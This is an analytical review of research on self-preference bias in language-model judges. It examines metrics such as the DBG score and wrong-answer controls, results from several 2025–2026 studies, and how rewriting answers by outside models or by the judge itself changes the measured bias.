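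When Qwen2.5-72B, the most capable judge, picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86 per cent of the time on MATH500 and 73 per cent of the time on MMLU.

A judge can have both a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate because the two are shares of different totals. Suppose a judge's answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 40, and the judge picks its own answer in 940 of the 960 and in 34 of the 40. The legitimate share is the share of these picks that are correct, which is 940 out of 974, or 96.5 per cent. The harmful rate is the share of its wrong answers that it still picks, which is 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent. The legitimate share is high because the judge's answers are rarely wrong, even though it usually picks them when they are.

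Models that did a task well also tended to judge it well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. On MATH500 and MMLU, however, the stronger models also had higher harmful rates, which Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

The harmful rate counts both favouritism and cases in which a judge accepts an answer only because it shares the judge's error. A model that calculates 15 when the right answer is 12 may pick a solution ending in 15 whoever wrote it.

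### Subtracting a gold judgment

Most requests to chatbots have no answer key. For these requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's verdicts with gold judgments from a panel of three models unrelated to the ones under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The result is the DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

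Let δ be the amount by which the judge's own answer is really better than the other one, and *b* the bonus that the judge gives its own answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An impartial judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference:

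DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The self-preference score is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives them. A positive score indicates self-preference.

The DBG score depends on the quality gap between the two models as well as on the bonus *b*, so the same bonus produces a lower score when the models are unequal. If the two answers are equally good, a bonus of 0.4 raises the judge's probability of picking its own from 50.0 to 59.9 per cent. If the judge's own answer is much better, with δ = 2, the same bonus raises the probability only from 88.1 to 91.7 per cent.

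On 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 per cent against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The gold panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent, so Qwen's DBG score, its own figure minus the panel's, is −2.2 points. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave each model's answers 50.0 per cent, but the panel gave Llama's answers 45.5, so Llama's score is +4.5. Without the panel, Qwen would seem to favour itself, because it gave its own answers a higher win rate than Llama gave them.

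Differences this small are meaningful only if the panel is accurate, since 2.2 points is just 11 of the 500 verdicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the panel on 100 requests answered by a large and a small Llama model. The panel gave the large model a win rate of 66 per cent and human annotators gave it 63, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 verdicts. With those win rates, they would agree on about 54 by chance. The win rates were close partly because the disagreements nearly cancelled, and they might not cancel on another pair of models. If the panel were 3 points too generous to Qwen, Qwen's true score would be +0.8 and Llama's +1.5.

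Chen, Wang and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had 2.1. However, the formula assumes that, apart from any preference for its own answers, the judge rates both answers accurately, and a model with half a billion parameters probably doesn't. A judge that chose at random would give its own answers a win rate of 50 per cent. If the panel gave them 8 per cent, the DBG score would be 42 points without any favouritism.

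### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add a control to separate favouritism from poor judging. They take a question on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or on which a gold panel rated it worse than a reference model's answer. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and ask the judge to choose again. Neither answer in this second comparison is the judge's own, so a vote for the losing answer there can't be self-preference.

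excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

Roytburg and colleagues reran experiments from four earlier papers in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

The table shows what the control changes for the Qwen judges on AlpacaEval. The winning answers in every row come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The third column is the first percentage minus the excess.

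| Judge | Votes for its own losing answers | Votes for others' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge voted for losing answers half the time regardless of which model wrote them, so its very high DBG score probably reflects guessing. The larger judges voted for losing answers less often, but the drop was steeper for other models' answers than for their own. This suggests that the larger Qwen models make fewer bad choices overall, but that the bad choices they do make are more biased towards their own answers.

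The control can also reveal a difference between two judges with similar raw rates. Roytburg and colleagues took QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, from a study of disguised authorship. On this test, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers 30.0 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 35.3 per cent. But Qwen picked other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more often than its own, while Llama 4 Scout picked them 6.5 points less often.

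On MATH500, measured self-preference fell by 98.8 per cent on average, but this average includes judges with a negative excess, which offset those with a positive one. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20.0 points, though this was measured on only 20 wrong answers.

The bias persisted most clearly on MMLU and on open-ended tasks. On MMLU, the excess was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. All three judges tested on truthfulness had an excess of 9 to 12 points, and the same three had an excess of 3 to 8 points on translation. Gemma-2-9B had an excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval.

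### Are the matched answers equally wrong?

Some wrong answers are harder to reject than others. One solution may contain a slip in the last line while another makes no sense from the start. If the errors in the judge's own answers are subtler than those in the replacements, even an impartial judge would vote for its own answers more often, and the excess votes would overstate the bias. If its errors are cruder, the excess would understate the bias.

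GPT-4's results on news summaries may understate its self-preference. Its excess was −17.8 and −22.8 points on the two datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used to show self-preference. But the replacement summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's correct preference for them could then mask a real bias.

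The trend among the Qwen judges could have the opposite problem. A strong model's losing answers are probably near misses, while some of the replacements may come from much weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by comparing each judge's overall win rate with that of its replacements. The rates were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes a large mismatch in ability unlikely, but it doesn't show that two losing answers to the same question are equally bad.

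A judge that wrongly calculates 15 may vote for any answer of 15, including its own. As a stricter check, Roytburg and colleagues therefore kept only the replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that a repeated mistake would favour both equally. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys, the excess hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B (from 11.6 to 11.8 points), fell for Qwen2.5-72B (from 12.8 to 7.9) and rose for Llama-3.3-70B (from 4.4 to 13.5).

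Repeated mistakes therefore don't explain the bias of these three large judges, although its estimated size depends a good deal on which replacements are used. Open-ended tasks have no final answer to match, so the results on AlpacaEval, truthfulness and translation are less secure. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that being unable to measure how much worse a losing answer is matters most on such tasks.

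### Answers of equal quality

Style tests usually compare texts that are both acceptable, so measurements on good answers are more relevant than those on wrong ones. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

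The researchers then measured how often each judge picked its own answer over an equal one in both orders. For a baseline, they used pairs of equal answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and measured how often the judge picked it in both orders. They subtracted this baseline from the rate at which the judge picked its own answer.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, a bias of −0.229.

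A judge can also look impartial because it can't tell good answers from bad. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each judge on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Only 13 of the 20 judges chose the better answer at least 80 per cent of the time. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than that, and three fell between.

The quality matching is rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three experts also grouped a sample of answers by quality, with the sample weighted towards close cases. Their groups agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels for 79.8 per cent of pairs.

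A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline covers every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge can consistently pick only one answer from a pair, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever the judge's tastes.

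Suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two equally good answers and tends to write long answers itself. It might pick its own answer in 80 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 50 per cent. Its apparent self-preference would be 0.30, even though it would have picked equally long answers from any other source just as often. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it prefers a style other than its own.

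Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This cut the bias of four biased judges by an average of 31.5 per cent. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9 per cent, so the other three must have improved much less on average.

A simpler remedy is to ask the judge to reason before it decides, but the evidence for this has weakened. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the harmful rate, especially in models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they used the wrong-answer control. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B's excess fell from 12.9 to 10.3 points on MMLU but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 on MATH500. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

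### Same answer, different judges

If a researcher keeps the same answers and changes the judge, any taste that all judges share cancels out. In the AlpacaEval comparison, Qwen gave its own answers 52.3 per cent and Llama gave the same answers 50.0 per cent. The difference of 2.3 points is the sum of the two models' DBG scores, and any error in the gold panel cancels out of it. But we can't tell from this difference how much of the bias belongs to each judge.

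*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice of comparison matters. Four families of open models from 2024 judged one another's answers, with judges and writers of different sizes so that no model judged its own text. The simple difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others gave a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for 01.AI's Yi. These figures mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, as their correlation with answer quality was 0.95.

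Comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers gave a different result. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers 62.0 per cent of the time, while the other judges preferred them 54.4 per cent of the time. The Yi judge preferred Yi answers 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for the other judges. Both judges therefore had a bias of 7.6 points, but Qwen's had looked larger because its answers were strong, and Yi's had been hidden because its answers were weak. The average bias across the four families was 6.7 points.

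Awuni and colleagues also found some evidence that judges favour predictable wording. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave each token of other families' text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, but doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

The same approach shows a large bias in current models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The measure is:

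answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is +2. The average bias over all models and questions was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

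Poor judging can't explain this pattern. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers in the middle on average, so it would appear to favour them if they were weak and disfavour them if they were strong. Since every ranking uses the same eight places, these errors would average to zero across the models.

The judges' medical opinions could explain the bias of 1.22 places, though. A model that recommends a certain drug will probably rank answers recommending that drug higher, and its own answer is always among them. Holding the answer fixed controls for its quality but not for whether the judge agrees with it. The bias is therefore compatible with the small remainder that Roytburg and colleagues found, because their control compares two texts that the same judge might rate as equally convincing.

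Being the author doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make a judge favor its own work, since Chae and colleagues found that judges gave practically no bonus to their own choice of story ingredients. Telling the medical judges which model wrote each answer even reduced their bias by 0.09 places.

### What this means for rewrites

In a rewrite test, the judge's opinions about the subject should largely cancel out, but differences in writing quality may not. For example, Claude Opus 5 might score the plain argument about Mill Street at 6.0 and its own confident rewrite at 6.5.

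Another model's rewrite can help show whether any of that half-point comes from Opus 5 favoring its own wording. GPT-5.5 can rewrite the same plain argument in the same confident style, and Opus 5 can score that version too. If that version also gets 6.5, there is no sign of self-preference. If it gets 6.3, Opus 5 has scored its own rewrite 0.2 points higher.

That excess is self-preference only if the two rewrites are equally good and equally confident. Opus 5 may have written a clearer sentence, or may have changed "less" to "far less" where GPT-5.5 did not. Human raters or judges unrelated to either rewriter can help check this. If they also score the Opus 5 rewrite 0.2 points higher, it is probably better or appeals to a taste that judges share. If they score the two rewrites equally, the excess is particular to Opus 5.

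## What happens to self-preference when answers are rewritten

Rewording a judge's own answers without changing their content should weaken its preference for them if that preference comes from the wording, but should make little difference if the judge favours them because it agrees with them. Researchers have tested this by rewriting answers before the judge compares them, and the results depend on the rewriter and on which answers are rewritten.

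| Rewriter | What it changes | Judge's bias towards its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| An outside model | Both answers, into a new style | Falls |
| An outside model | Two words of the judge's answer | Falls |
| The judge | The whole of the competitor's answer | Rises |

The rise is surprising because when the judge paraphrases both answers, both end up in its own wording, which should reduce its self-preference. The rise also matters for style tests, where one model often does both the rewriting and the judging.

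### An outside model restyles both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues measure self-preference with the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a gold panel gives those same answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers to AlpacaEval requests, putting both answers from each pair of models into either an "attractive" or a humorous style. DeepSeek-V3 was normally part of the gold panel, so they removed it for this experiment.

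| Judge | Competitor | New style | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell by 30 to 62 per cent. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may account for some of the rest.

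The smaller changes are hard to interpret. The change in the last row amounts to 4 verdicts out of 500, and the choice of panel has a larger effect. With DeepSeek-V3 on the panel, the two Llama models scored 21.6 and 0.4 on their original answers. Removing it changed each score by 2.9 points, which is more than rewriting changed three of the four scores.

Adding the two judges' scores avoids this problem, because the panel's verdict cancels out of the total. For the Llama pair, the total was 22.0 with either panel, and it fell to 8.6 after rewriting. For the Qwen pair, it fell from 10.4 to 7.1. The two models in each pair therefore disagreed less about whose answers were better after DeepSeek-V3 restyled them.

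A rewrite can reduce a judge's disagreement with the panel without reducing its favouritism. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, without chat training, and may often have guessed. A judge that only guesses picks its own answers about half the time, so if the panel gives those answers a win rate of 30 per cent, the DBG score is 20 points. If DeepSeek-V3's rewrite then hides some of their faults and the panel gives them 42 per cent, the score drops to 8, even though the judge never favoured its own answers. The score fell much less for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had chat training and probably guesses less.

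It is also unclear how much content survived the rewrites. The only check was an embedding plot, which is one of the weakest kinds of check, and it covered answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is not one of the four models in the table. A humorous rewrite could easily drop a detail to make room for a joke. If DeepSeek-V3 removed details that distinguished the two answers, the judges would have had less to disagree about for reasons unrelated to style.

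### Two words in the judge's own answer

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried a much smaller change. They used 2,086 questions from the QuALITY reading test, whose passages average about 4,200 words. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each picked one of four options and gave a short reason. Each model then judged pairs of these answers with the passage provided. The researchers kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer and the verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

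The analysis focuses on "harmful" cases, in which the judge's own answer is wrong and its competitor's is right. Larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy dropped most in these cases. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave its own answers a win rate of 73 per cent when they deserved 66 per cent.

In a separate prompt, each judge also had to say which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, picking an answer as correct and claiming to have written it correlated at 0.63. If both kinds of choice were evenly split, the judge would have named the same answer in both prompts about 82 per cent of the time. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that recognition drives self-preference, but a judge may instead claim the answer it prefers, which is also possible in the tests by Panickssery and colleagues.

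Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in each of the judge's answers with synonyms to make the answers harder for the judge to recognise. It could not replace common function words or words from the question, and the competitor's answer stayed as it was. The idea comes from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on the fact that a small edit tends to make a model's own text much less predictable to that model.

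The swap made all five judges more accurate in the harmful cases. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four more judges. The table gives their accuracy in the harmful cases and how often they recognised their own answers overall.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
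| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Accuracy rose and recognition fell for every judge, as predicted, but the sizes of the two changes don't match. Mistral Small's accuracy rose by 6.7 points, about twice as much as any other judge's, while its recognition fell by only 1.2 points. Its recognition had little room to fall because it was already correct only one time in twelve. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, even if a reply had to be right in both orders to count as correct.

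Recognition also doesn't predict how biased these judges were before the swap. Mistral Small almost never identified its own work and GPT-OSS usually did, yet they picked their own wrong answers in 73 and 72 per cent of the harmful cases. For Mistral Small at least, the swap must have worked in some way other than by preventing recognition.

One possible explanation is that rewriting may weaken self-preference by making the answer less predictable to the judge. If two words in a 40-word answer are replaced with synonyms that are each a hundred times less probable to the judge, the answer's perplexity rises by a factor of 10,000^(1/40), or about 26 per cent, leaving aside any effect on the words that follow. A judge that prefers predictable text would then rate its own answer lower, even if it had never recognized the answer as its own.

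### Did the edit damage the answer?

A simpler explanation is that the judge marked its own answer down because a clumsy synonym had made it worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this in three ways.

Judges that had written neither answer also evaluated the same edited pairs. If the edit had made the answer worse, these judges should have reacted to it as much as the model that wrote it did. Instead, every judge reacted significantly more when the edited answer was its own.

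This comparison is uneven because, in a harmful case, the judge assessing its own work has by definition got the question wrong, while some of the third-party judges will have got it right. A judge that answered correctly will reject the wrong option however it is phrased, so changing two words can't change its verdict much. A fairer comparison would include only third-party judges that had chosen the same wrong option. The choice of judges could matter on this test, because Roytburg and colleagues found no excess self-preference for two of the three QuALITY judges they rechecked against other models' wrong answers.

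The human study is more convincing. Thirty annotators compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers without knowing which was which. Five people assessed each pair, and the 2,500 judgments showed no significant preference for either version. If the ratings are roughly independent, a study of this size would probably detect a preference as small as 53 to 47. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3 as another stand-in for human judgment, and its assessments showed that the swap made very little difference to quality. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from damage that people can notice.

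Mahbub and Feng also measured accuracy over all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was correct. The change ranged from +5.35 points for Llama 3.1 8B to −2.80 for DeepSeek-V3, and six of the nine judges improved. They conclude that the swap preserves legitimate self-preference, but the losses suggest otherwise for some judges. Mistral Small gained 6.7 points in the harmful cases but lost 0.26 points overall, so it must have rejected more of its own correct answers.

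A rough calculation gives the same result for DeepSeek-V3, whose own answer was the correct one in about 66 per cent of pairs. Its accuracy as a judge rose in the other 34 per cent, so an overall loss of 2.80 points means it lost more than 4 points in the pairs where its own answer was correct. The swap seems to have made these two judges favour their own answers less, whether those answers were right or wrong. That is the expected effect of removing a preference for familiar wording, but it doesn't make the judges any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

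### Restyled code

Researchers can check content more strictly when the answers are programs, because they can run both versions. Mahbub and Feng took cases in which Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B had written a faulty solution to a programming task and another model had written a correct one. They had an outside model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewrite the faulty program in a different coding style, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into declarative code, while leaving the comments unchanged. They discarded the 2 per cent of rewrites whose output differed from the original's on any test.

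Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate when judging its own answers against those of five of its six competitors, and its accuracy stayed the same for the sixth. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three and stayed the same against the other three. Some of these comparisons include very few verdicts, and one rise from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent could reflect a single changed verdict out of six.

For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy again improved without a fall in recognition. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 22.7 to 54.5 per cent while its recognition went from 13.6 to 14.3. Against Mistral 7B, its accuracy rose from 37.5 to 50.0 per cent and its recognition stayed at 12.5. For the other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, recognition did fall in all three comparisons where accuracy improved.

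The rewritten programs behaved like the originals on the inputs tested, but the tests don't show whether the faults were equally hard to see. A capable coding model may lay out a program more clearly, which can expose a mistake. Giving both versions to a third-party judge, as in the synonym experiment, would help rule this out.

### The judge paraphrases its competitor

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, keeping the meaning, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition went up, and the judges picked their own wrong answers more often than before. Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall, because changing just two words weakens it and paraphrasing should remove the difference in style altogether.

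Recognition rose even though the judge had by then written the words of both answers. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to "shared belief", meaning that the judge, with no stylistic difference to go on, picks the answer it agrees with. The judge judged its option correct when it first answered, and it tends to reach the same conclusion when it reads the passage again in a new prompt. It then both prefers that answer and identifies it as its own.

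This account of the recognition test seems right, and it weakens the case that recognition causes self-preference. If a judge picks the answer it agrees with when asked which one it wrote, the correlation of 0.63 partly reflects that the recognition and preference tests both measure which answer the judge agrees with.

It doesn't fully explain why self-preference rose, however, because the judge held the same belief before the paraphrase. Let *b* be the advantage that the judge's answer gets because the judge agrees with it, and *s* the advantage it gets from familiar wording. If the two simply add up:

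lead before paraphrasing = b + s

lead after a perfect paraphrase = (b + s) − s = b

Giving the competitor the same wording bonus should cut the lead by *s*, and belief would then account for all of the remaining preference.

Something else must have changed. One possibility is that belief counts for more when the two answers are worded alike, so the influences don't simply add up. Mahbub and Feng's account requires this version of shared belief. Another is that *s* was negative for some judges, meaning that they had preferred the competitor's wording to their own, and the paraphrase removed that wording. The remaining possibility is that the paraphrase made the competitor's answer worse.

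Suppose that *b* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.2 in log-odds, so the judge picks its own wrong answer 69 per cent of the time. A perfect paraphrase would remove *s* and lower this to 65 per cent. If the paraphrase also made the competitor's argument less clear, and this added 0.4 to the judge's preference for its own answer, the total would be 1.0 and the judge would pick its own answer 73 per cent of the time. A change in the content of one answer could therefore produce the whole increase.

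A judge may be particularly likely to blur an answer it disagrees with. Imagine that the competitor's reason for repainting the crossing on Mill Street is this:

> Drivers in three of last year's five accidents didn't see the lines, so new paint deals with the cause.

A judge that had favoured a traffic light might paraphrase it as:

> Some drivers reported not seeing the lines, so new paint might help.

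The paraphrase keeps the recommendation and would pass a casual check, but it omits the figures and weakens the conclusion, so an impartial reader would find it less persuasive. The judge might also claim authorship of its own answer more often when the competing answer is weaker, so this drift in content could explain the rise in recognition as well.

The experiment doesn't rule out that paraphrasing may have made the competitor's answers worse. Mahbub and Feng's human study covered the synonym swaps, but they report no similar check of the paraphrases. They also acknowledge that they haven't explored altering both answers. If the judge had paraphrased its own answer too, any general loss of quality from paraphrasing would have affected both answers. Third-party judges could then have compared each paraphrase with its original to see whether the competitor's answers had lost more.

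In the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, one outside model restyled both answers, and the bias fell. This is what one would expect if the damage in Mahbub and Feng's experiment came from rewriting only one answer. But the two experiments differ in their tasks, their judges and who rewrote what, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Swapping reasons and answers

Mahbub and Feng tested whether style or belief influences the judge more. In each harmful case, they paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The judge should stay with the wrong option if belief has the stronger influence, and switch to the correct one if familiar wording does.

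The three larger models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) moved towards the correct option when it came with their own reasoning. The two smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the larger models favour their own writing even over the option they chose earlier, and that the competitor's reasoning reinforced the smaller models' wrong answers.

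A simpler reading is that the judges are impartial but swayed by good arguments, which would produce the same pattern. Larger models generally write better explanations than smaller ones, so for a large judge the swap often attaches the better explanation to the correct option. For a small judge, the competitor usually writes the better explanation, so the swap attaches it to the wrong option. Mahbub and Feng note that they didn't control for persuasiveness, tone or length. Third-party verdicts on the swapped answers would show how much of the change depends on who wrote the reasoning.

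### Shared belief without shared authorship

Judges also favour answers they agree with when someone else wrote them, which adds to the evidence for shared belief from the paraphrases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models in turn as the answer key for other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

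Judges may rely on their own knowledge even when the prompt supplies the answer. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges graded answers against a reference that the researchers had sometimes replaced with a different one. All the judges applied the replaced references much less accurately, and they often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. Accuracy generally fell more when the replacement was random than when it was plausible, which suggests that judges are more likely to ignore a reference that conflicts more sharply with their knowledge.

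These results support Mahbub and Feng's view that one can't eliminate self-preference altogether, because that would require a judge whose verdicts don't depend on what it believes to be correct. Mahbub and Feng suggest aiming instead for a judge that doesn't rely too heavily on its prior beliefs. A judge can also score an answer too highly without agreeing with it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge identified the key error in a student's solution and still gave it too high a score.

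If belief matters this much, self-preference should shrink when every writer works from the same facts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-analyses an experiment that met this condition. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, described products, research papers and films, and each then chose between a model's description and a person's description of the same item. Every judge strongly preferred model-written text, but showed hardly any extra preference for its own. For products, judges chose their own model's description over the human one 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

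The same analysis gives a much larger premium, 0.148, for an experiment in which four older models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a database and one written by a model. When a model wrote the passage itself, the passage restated what the model already believed, so its own text was also text it agreed with. The larger premium fits the explanation that models prefer text that shares their beliefs, but with only four models the interval is very wide (0.001 to 0.296), and the two experiments measured different kinds of choice.

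It is less clear how far this applies to current judges. Ansari and colleagues found that eight judges from 2026 all favoured their own medical answers, and suggest that the cause may be a shared style or a preference for certain kinds of evidence. They didn't rewrite the answers, so their results can't separate the two explanations. If the cause is a preference for certain evidence, the idea of belief would have to include views about evidence, since two models can agree on a treatment and still differ over whether a clinical trial or a guideline better supports it.

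### When the judge rewrites for a style test

In a style test, the judge's beliefs cancel out only if the rewriter leaves the claims unchanged. If the same model rewrites and judges, it may shift a claim toward its own beliefs and will then rate the change favorably.

Suppose a judge model rewrites an answer to make it more confident, then scores both versions, and the answer includes the statement that paint costs less than a traffic light. If the model already rates the claim that paint is much cheaper as true, it might change "less" to "far less". It would then rate the confident version as more accurate and give it a higher score. If the model rates paint as unlikely to help, it might write a half-hearted confident version and then rate it as unconvincing. The apparent effect of confidence would differ between the two cases, even if the model had no general tendency to score confident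 answers higher or lower.

Using an outside rewriter avoids this, but if the judge wrote the plain version, the confident version will contain another model's wording, which may make the judge seem to dislike confidence. Even a light rewrite could have this effect. The first confident version of the Mill Street argument added two words, a change about as small as the synonym swap. The four additional judges' gains of 3 to 7 points show that an edit of this size can change verdicts, but they are not an estimate of the error from rewriting because they come from pairs of answers that disagreed on the facts.

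If one model rewrites both versions, as in RATE, any bonus for wording should largely cancel out. The bias that remained in Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment is less worrying here because the answers in their pairs differed in content. But if the judge is also the rewriter, its beliefs may still affect the confident and tentative versions differently.

A judge that writes its own rewrites may rewrite a text differently when it agrees with it. To test for this, a researcher can ask the judge whether it agrees with each base text before any rewriting. Suppose that in the judge's own rewrites, confident wording raises the score by 0.4 points where the judge agrees and by 0.1 where it disagrees. The judge could be rewarding confidence more in claims it accepts. But if confident wording raises the score by 0.2 in both groups when an outside model rewrites the same texts, the difference must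 come from how the judge rewrote them.

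## Separating the author, the rewriter and the judge

The easiest way to protect against self-preference is to have a model that isn't a judge do the rewriting. No judge can then favour its own rewrites, and the сhange requires no extra rewrites or verdicts. Researchers can add further controls, but these require more of both.

### Choosing an outside rewriter

An outside rewriter works best when people wrote the base texts. If the judge wrote them, it may score the originals higher because the wording is its own, which would look like a penalty for the new style.

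A model outside the judge pool may still be related to the judges. Mahbub and Feng chose Llama 3.3 70B to replace words in the judges' answers because it was not one of the five judges, but three of the five were Llama models. If those three favor Llama wording, the edit would have reduced the answers' appeal less for them than for the Qwen and DeepSeek judges. The experiment would then understate how much the edit weakened the Llama judges' self-preference. The error is probably small because the edit changed only two words, but a full rewrite could make it larger.

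The rewriter may also be one of the models that supply the gold judgments. Chen, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to restyle answers, so they removed it from their gold panel. It had rewritten both answers in each pair, so any bonus for its own wording should have cancelled out. Removing it was still the cautious choice, since one answer may have needed more rewriting than the other, but this left a panel of two models, with no third vote to settle disagreements.

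### Neutral rewrites

Even an unrelated rewriter corrects typos and smooths phrasing, and any judge may reward that. Having the same model rewrite both of the compared texts mostly solves this problem. In RATE, the model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result back to the original style, and the two rewrites are compared. In the peer-review study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the model produces rewrites in two opposite styles.

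Another control is a neutral rewrite. The researcher gives the rewriter the same base text twice, asking it once to make the text confident and once to reword it without changing its tone. The style effect is the difference between the judge's verdicts on the two versions. Both versions have been rewritten once, whereas RATE's restored text has been rewritten twice. The rewriter also never has to undo its own changes. Ji and colleagues used paraphrases of this kind as a baseline for research ideas.

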